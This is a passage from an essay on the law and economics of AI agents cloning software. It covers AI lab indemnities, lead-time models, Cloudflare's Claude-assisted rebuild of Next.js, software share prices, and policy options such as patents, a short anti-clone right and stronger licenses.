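All four promises suit a company whose programmer unknowingly accepts a suggestion that matches somebody else's code, but they are poorly suited to cloning. A customer that wants a clone has asked the lab, in writing, to copy a named product. That request doesn't prove an intention to infringe, because imitation is usually lawful, but the lab can use it to argue that the customer should have known the risk. If the customer supplied decompiled code, the exclusions for inputs also apply.

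The exclusions for modified and combined output are even broader. Almost nobody sells an agent's code without editing it or connecting it to other software. Read literally, Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms could leave most finished products uncovered, although the lab would presumably have to show that the change or combination caused the claim. A company planning to sell a clone should try to negotiate these exclusions before it starts work.

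Indemnities for intellectual property claims also don't normally cover breach of contract. WPL owed SAS $79 million because it broke a license, and a customer whose agent did the same would probably have to pay the judgment itself. Anthropic's and OpenAI's business terms can also require the customer to compensate the lab if somebody sues the lab over the customer's inputs or prohibited use.

People with ordinary consumer subscriptions generally have no indemnity. Companies large enough to negotiate can pass some of the risk to the lab, and other clone makers carry nearly all of it. An individual who sells an infringing clone may be unable to pay damages. Since *Cox* makes it difficult to recover from the lab, the owner of the original would then bear the loss.

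## What cheap cloning does to the economics of software

The owner of a cloned program often has nobody to sue, because a true behavioral clone infringes nothing. The owner loses sales and may decide that the next program isn't worth writing. Two groups of scholars developed the theory behind this long before AI agents existed, and both concluded that the key factor is lead time, the period in which a new product sells before close copies arrive. Cheap cloning shortens that period, but AI agents also make new programs cheaper to write, and customers pay for many things that a clone doesn't include. Market evidence from 2026 doesn't yet show that cloning is discouraging new software.

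### The Manifesto

In 1994, law professors Pamela Samuelson and Jerome Reichman wrote *A Manifesto Concerning the Legal Protection of Computer Programs* with computer scientist Randall Davis and Lotus founder Mitchell Kapor. *A New View of Intellectual Property and Software* (Davis, Samuelson and colleagues, 1996) summarized the manifesto for programmers.

Software customers don't get the source code, and the license usually forbids decompiling the binary, so they are paying for the program's behavior. Copyright doesn't protect that behavior. Patents require an invention that isn't obvious, and most improvements to software are small and build on earlier ones. Trade secret law doesn't help much either, because anyone who uses a program can see many of its best ideas. Steve Jobs, for example, saw what Apple should build just from a demonstration at Xerox in 1979.

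Davis and colleagues admitted that plenty of industries survive without legal protection for their designs, but they thought software was different because it has so little natural lead time. A company that copies a new car engine still has to build a prototype, a factory and a dealer network, and the original maker has the market to itself in the meantime. Software cloners need none of these, and they also spend far less than the original developer did. Paperback Software sold its clone of the Lotus 1-2-3 spreadsheet for about $69 when Lotus's own program cost about $300.

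The Manifesto describes the software market of 2026 better than the market of its own time. Borland had needed nearly three years to build its rival to 1-2-3, which gave Lotus a reasonable lead.

### Cost, delay and boat hulls

Samuelson and Scotchmer (2002), in *The Law and Economics of Reverse Engineering*, argued that the law lets people take apart and copy manufactured goods because copying is usually expensive or slow, and either is enough to protect the original maker. Delay works like a short intellectual property right, while high cost protects the maker through licensing, because a rival will pay for a license if copying would cost more.

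A rival has to notice that a product is worth copying, study it, build its own version and bring that to market. AI agents have cut the studying and building from months to days, but they help less with noticing the product and selling the copy. They also weaken the owner's position in licensing talks, because a rival has little reason to pay $100,000 for a license to a program that an agent can rebuild for $251, the cost of rebuilding gotree.

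Samuelson and Scotchmer did find one case in which copying manufactured goods had become too easy. In the 1970s boatbuilders began using a rival's finished hull to form a mold, then using the mold to make identical hulls very cheaply. Twelve states banned this method, known as plug-molding. The Supreme Court struck down Florida's ban in *Bonito Boats* (1989) because it conflicted with federal patent policy, and Congress passed its own protection for boat hulls in 1998.

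The two scholars thought the Court had given too little attention to the economics, but they thought Florida's law was badly designed. The law covered old hulls as well as new ones, required no originality and never expired. Bonito Boats had been selling its hull for eight years before the defendant copied it, which is plenty of time to recover the cost of a design.

Plug-molding is the closest precedent for AI cloning because a new tool suddenly made a lawful kind of copying cheap. *Bonito Boats* suggests that a state could not ban behavioral clones, so any new right would have to come from Congress.

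### A model of lead time

Suppose a company is deciding whether to write a program that plans hospital shifts. A simple formula gives the project's value in today's money:

`V = π(1 − e^(−rL))/r + c·e^(−rL)/r − F`

- π is the yearly profit before clones arrive, and c is the yearly profit afterward.
- L is the lead time in years.
- r is the discount rate, which makes later profits count for less.
- F is the cost of developing the program.

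The formula adds the profits earned during the lead time to the smaller profits earned after it, then subtracts the development cost. The figures below are invented and use a profit of $4 million a year before clones arrive and a discount rate of 10%.

| Situation | Development cost | Lead time | Yearly profit after clones | Value of the project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying is slow | $10m | 4 years | $0.5m | +$6.5m |
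| Copying is fast | $10m | 3 months | $0.5m | −$4.1m |
| Copying is fast and creation is cheap | $2m | 3 months | $0.5m | +$3.9m |
| The same, but clones take all the profit | $2m | 3 months | $0 | −$1.0m |
| Creation is expensive, but more customers stay | $10m | 3 months | $1m | +$0.7m |

If the program costs $10 million to develop and earns $0.5 million a year in profit after the company loses its lead, that lead must last about a year and a half for the company to break even. Fast cloning would therefore stop the project unless AI also made the program much cheaper to write. Whether the project goes ahead depends on whether the cost of creating software falls faster than the cost of copying it.

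Lead time can't fall below zero, but development costs can keep falling, which favors the creation of new programs. A profit of $500,000 a year forever is worth $5 million at this discount rate, so a program that earns it and costs less than $5 million is worth writing even if clones appear on the first day. With a three-month lead, the $10 million program becomes worthwhile again once its cost falls by about 41%.

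This works only if the company keeps some profit after the clones arrive. It may not, because some cloners don't need to earn anything from the clone itself. ArtCraft, for example, will cover part of the cost of its free programs by selling AI tokens (Thubron 2026, *"Software is over"*, TechSpot). A company can't match a price of zero for long unless it has something else to sell.

Failed projects make the problem worse. A cloner copies only the successes, so, as Samuelson and Scotchmer note, it avoids the cost of ideas that didn't work. If each attempt costs $2 million and only one in five succeeds, the original company spends $10 million for every successful program, and a three-month lead is too short again.

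The formula also leaves out customers, who benefit from cheap cloning unless the prospect of it deters everyone from writing the original program. A law that delays clones does more good than harm only for programs that would not exist without it, and nobody can reliably identify those in advance.

### How Cloudflare rebuilt Next.js

A February 2026 rewrite of Next.js, a popular framework for building websites, suggests that the cost of copying was falling faster, at least at that time. Vercel develops Next.js and gives it away under the permissive MIT license, and earns money by hosting sites built with it. Next.js prepared those sites in an undocumented format that suited Vercel's servers, which made them awkward to host elsewhere.

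Cloudflare, a competing host, had already tried to rebuild Next.js without AI and given up. Steve Faulkner, an engineering manager there, tried again with Claude. He reports in *How we rebuilt Next.js with AI in one week* that the work took more than 800 sessions and about $1,100 in tokens. The result, called vinext, covered 94% of the Next.js interface.

Faulkner spent a couple of hours planning the design with Claude, then gave it one task at a time. Claude wrote the code and tests, and if a test failed, it received the error message and tried again. Faulkner corrected it regularly because it sometimes wrote plausible code that didn't match what Next.js does. He thinks the project succeeded because Next.js had excellent documentation and thousands of tests, and because Vite, an open-source tool, already did much of the difficult work.

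The $1,100 therefore leaves out a lot, including Faulkner's own time and the years other people had spent on Vite and the Next.js tests. He copied some of those tests, as the MIT license allows. InfoQ (2026) quotes a commenter who thought the real achievement was Vite, which humans had built. Vinext also wasn't a full replacement for Next.js. It could not yet generate a site's static pages in advance, and Cloudflare called it experimental.

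In *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, Gergely points out that the customer Cloudflare described as using vinext "in production" was running a beta site. He also thinks Vercel's chief executive was fair to attack the program's security. He still estimates that AI made the rewrite at least 100 times faster, while engineers generally reported average gains of around 10% from AI tools. He suspects the difference comes from the tests, which let an agent check its own work.

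Those two numbers exaggerate the advantage of copying over creating, because one is a guess about a single ideal project and the other is an average over all kinds of work. Both also date from early 2026, and the models have improved a great deal since. Once a company has decided what a new program should do and written tests for it, an agent can probably write the original about as quickly as a clone. The company still has to find out what customers want, which the cloner can skip.

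### Hiding the tests

Another commenter quoted by InfoQ pointed out that careful developers make their programs easier to clone by documenting them well. Good tests have the same effect. Several writers have suggested that developers keep their tests private, but the best-known example turned out to be a joke.

*tldraw issue* (Willison, 2026) first reported that tldraw, a library for drawing on screen, was moving its tests to a private repository because of the Next.js rewrite. An update explained that the developer had been joking. A related proposal to translate the source code into Traditional Chinese to confuse AI agents was also a joke. Moving the tests would have slowed the team down, and the developer thought tldraw's value came from continuing to make good product decisions.

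The database SQLite keeps its most thorough tests private and, according to Gergely, makes money from them by selling advanced testing to customers. This practice is much older than AI cloning. In *Open Source in the age of AI*, O'Nolan writes that open-source maintainers have long kept tests private to stop competitors from exploiting their work, but doesn't name a project. O'Nolan, who founded the publishing platform Ghost, also says that Substack copied large pieces of Ghost's code. Copying code is an older problem than cloning, and copyright does address it.

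Keeping tests private offers limited protection because a rival can create its own by running the program. The rival's tests may, however, miss rare cases that took the original developers years to discover.

Some projects have closed their source for other reasons. The scheduling company Cal.com did so in April 2026 and said its only reason was that AI had made security flaws in public code easier to find (quoted in Slashdot, *Cal.com Is Going Closed Source Because of AI*, 2026).

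### What a clone doesn't copy

A clone of the customer-sorting program would file McDonald with MacDonald, but it would come without the shop's corrected customer records or support when an update fails. In the model, advantages like these records and support raise the profit that remains after clones arrive. The company with the $10 million program and the three-month lead breaks even if it keeps about $920,000 a year, or 23% of its earlier profit.

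They don't all offer the same protection:

- **Data and users.** A cloned marketplace starts with no buyers or sellers.
- **Hosting.** Gergely expects companies with cheaper or more reliable servers to keep an advantage, which is partly why Cloudflare could afford to give vinext away.
- **Support and responsibility.** A hospital wants a supplier that will answer the phone and accept blame if a shift goes unstaffed.
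- **Trust in a name.** Ronacher (2026), in *AI And The Ship of Theseus*, suggests that developers rely on trademarks more than on licenses, since a rewrite can't take the name without permission.
- **The trouble of switching.** This used to protect almost every established program, but AI is weakening it. Vinext comes with instructions that let a customer's own agent convert an existing Next.js site.

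Programs that one person can choose and replace are the most exposed to cloning. Selland (2026), in *The SaaSpocalypse May Be Overstated, But It’s Not Wrong*, expects personal productivity tools to lose business first and company-wide systems such as Salesforce to lose it later, one task at a time. ArtCraft's choice of targets fits that prediction, because a freelance designer can try a Photoshop replacement without anyone else's approval.

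Subscription terms can hold customers for a while. Adobe charged subscribers half of their remaining payments if they left certain annual plans early. According to Thubron, the US government sued over those fees in 2024, and in March 2026 Adobe denied wrongdoing but agreed to a $150 million settlement that requires clearer terms and easier cancellation. The fees may have kept some customers for a few extra months, but Brandon Thomas says his annoyance at them was part of why he built the ArtCraft programs.

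### Share prices

Investors became seriously worried about software in early 2026, and a US software index fell more than 26% between late January and its low in April, according to a Chinese business article, 虎嗅网's *2026软件行业K 型分化* (2026). People called this the "SaaSpocalypse", after software as a service (SaaS), programs that customers rent online. In August, Henriques's *The SaaSpocalypse that wasn't* (2026) called it a misguided panic.

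*US software stocks hit 2026 highs as AI disruption fears fade* (Sunil, 2026) reported on 6 October that software shares had fully recovered. The recovery was uneven and didn't last for every company. *Salesforce Aktie* (AktienCheck, 2026) reported that by 22 November ServiceNow was down almost 43% since January and Salesforce had just lost 9.5% in a day.

The timing of these share price moves doesn't fit a reaction to cloning. The slide began before Cloudflare announced vinext, and software shares reached their high three days after ArtCraft announced its free Adobe replacements. Selland recalls that investors were afraid customers would write their own software with AI, which is a different threat from a rival's clone. Moadel (2026) reports in *Enterprise Software Stocks Fall as AI Financing Worries Spread* that another fall, on 16 October, followed doubts about who would pay for the AI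 building boom.

Salesforce and ServiceNow are also poor examples of companies threatened by clones, because their products hold customers' records and connect to many other systems. 虎嗅网 reports that ServiceNow's revenue grew 22% in the first quarter, during the panic.

AI can hurt a software company in at least four ways, and a law against clones would address only some of them:

| What happens | What the company would notice | Would a ban on clones help? |
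|---|---|---|
| A rival offers a clone | Customers leave for a nearly identical product or demand a lower price | Yes |
| Customers have AI write their own programs | Customers leave without choosing another supplier | Only if those programs closely imitate the original |
| AI does the work of some of the customers' staff | The same customers pay for fewer users | No |
| An AI lab sells an agent that does the job directly | Customers leave for a very different product | No |

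A company's records of why customers left would separate these effects far better than its share price does. Until somebody collects them, it's reasonable to think cloning explains only a small part of the losses.

### Patents after Alice

A patent can stop a clone that copyright allows, but the Supreme Court made many software patents hard to defend in *Alice v. CLS Bank* (2014). Alice owned patents on using a computer as a go-between in financial trades, so that neither side risked paying and getting nothing in return. The Court unanimously held the patents invalid because using a go-between was an abstract idea, already familiar in finance, and carrying it out on an ordinary computer added nothing inventive.

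A patent on matching Bill to William would probably fail, because clerks have always known that both names may belong to one person. A patent on a way of storing names that made computer searches faster would have a better chance. In 2016 the Federal Circuit upheld patents on an improved kind of database table.

In May 2025 Senators Tillis and Coons reintroduced the Patent Eligibility Restoration Act, which would replace the courts' exceptions with a shorter list. The bill would mainly benefit companies that can afford to file many patents. It could badly hurt makers of compatible products, because a patent on a file format or a way of exchanging data can block every program that uses it, and patent law has no equivalent of the fair use defense that protected Connectix.

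The best objection is that patents work on the wrong timescale. The Patent Office often takes two years or more to grant one, and clones of a successful program may be on sale for most of that time. The patent then lasts until 20 years after the application, which is much longer than the company in the model needs. Looser rules on abstract ideas also wouldn't protect the many useful features that are too obvious to patent.

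### A short right against clones

The Manifesto's proposal fits the problem better. Davis and colleagues wanted copyright to cover only a program's code, with a separate, brief ban on copying innovative behavior. They suspected the ban should last about two to five years, but admitted, "We don't know." Developers would register their innovations, and anyone who didn't want to wait for the ban to end could use them for a standard fee.

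To decide whether a program was a clone, a court would consider how much behavior it copied, how heavily its maker had relied on the original, and whether the two products competed for the same customers. A copy that an AI agent built from thousands of test runs and sold to the original's customers would count as a clone on all three factors.

In the model, a two-year ban would make the $10 million program worth writing, with a gain to the company of $1.3 million. A five-year ban would raise the gain to $8.8 million. But if AI had cut the development cost to $2 million, the company would have written the program without any ban. A two-year ban would then raise its gain from $3.9 million to $9.3 million, largely at its customers' expense.

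New companies would benefit most, because they have no established name or customer base to protect them when a larger rival copies their product. Established products would gain little. Chardet dates from 2006 and many of Photoshop's features from the 1990s, so even a five-year right would not have stopped most of the clones that made news in 2026. Next.js is a closer case, because Vercel released a stable version of its newer page-routing system in May 2023. A five-year right might have covered that system, but a two-year right would have expired.

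The right would affect compatible products differently depending on what they do. An accounting program that only exchanges data with the sorting program would be safe, because it does a different job. A replacement that runs customers' existing scripts, as WPL's did for SAS users, would have to wait to include recent features or pay for them. Samuelson and Scotchmer thought the law should, on balance, allow reverse engineering for compatibility, so a sensible version of the right would exempt whatever a program needs to communicate with other programs.

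Congress has tried something similar for computer chips. The Semiconductor Chip Protection Act of 1984 lets a rival copy a chip's design to study it, but requires the rival to do its own design work before selling a competing chip. Samuelson and Scotchmer approved because the extra work restored some of the cost and delay of copying. The same requirement would achieve almost nothing for software today, because a behavioral clone already has newly written code and an agent can produce it in days. A law for software would have to set a waiting period directly.

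Ginsburg (1994) made the best objections to the Manifesto in *Four Reasons and a Paradox*. She pointed out that the software industry was thriving and that the Manifesto contained no evidence that existing law was holding it back. She also warned against writing a law for a market that didn't exist yet, and cited a criticism that technology had already overtaken parts of the chip act. More than a hundred countries had just agreed to protect programs by copyright, and she doubted they would soon adopt something else.

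She was right about the timing, since software prospered for three decades without the new right. That record is weaker evidence now, because cloning was slow for nearly all of that time. Her warning about prediction still applies. Davis and colleagues wanted the period of protection to match the pace of the market, then about 12 to 18 months between releases. If AI reduces that interval to a few weeks, a two-year ban would cover dozens of releases, and Congress would be unlikely to revise it in time.

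### Stronger contracts

American courts already tend to enforce license terms against reverse engineering, as they did in a case that cost WPL $79 million. Congress could remove the remaining doubt by declaring that copyright law never overrides such terms. This would mostly benefit companies that deal directly with their customers, particularly online providers that can see who is using their services.

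License restrictions would hurt makers of compatible products more than any other remedy would. These makers usually have to run the original program to learn how it behaves, and a license can forbid that indefinitely, with no exemption for compatibility. Samuelson and Scotchmer warned that a complete ban on reverse engineering would in effect give companies perpetual rights over innovations they had never patented.

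Stronger contracts also wouldn't stop the most damaging clones. They wouldn't bind the people who download a free clone, and the clone's builder may be unable to pay damages. Legitimate competitors with money would obey the terms, so the law would mainly restrain the companies most likely to maintain a clone properly and support its users.

### No change

Leaving the law alone would benefit customers, who get cheaper programs, and the makers of compatible products, who keep their current freedoms. Weinberg, an advocate of open-source hardware, thinks extending software copyright to save open-source licenses would be a mistake. He points out that copyright doesn't cover much of what open hardware designers share, and that their community still works because people respect its norms.

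The comparison with open hardware is encouraging but incomplete. Someone who copies an open circuit board still has to buy parts and manufacture it, which gives the designer some of the natural lead time that Davis and colleagues found missing in software. Social pressure also works better on members of a community than on a company that wants the designer's customers.

The best objection to leaving the law alone is that companies will protect themselves through secrecy. They can move programs onto their own servers and publish less about how the programs work. Law360's *'Vibe Coding' Pushes Cos. To Rethink Copyright Protection* reports that businesses using AI-written code are already relying more on trade secrets, although their immediate worry is that they may not own a copyright in the code. More secrecy would make compatible products harder to build even if they remained legal.

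That harm is real, but it is smaller than the harm the other remedies would do. Congress would have a reason to reconsider if clones arrived too soon to leave any profit and developers therefore stopped starting projects that customers clearly wanted. To detect that, somebody would have to track how quickly clones of new programs appear, what happens to the originals' prices, and whether their makers go on to write more software.
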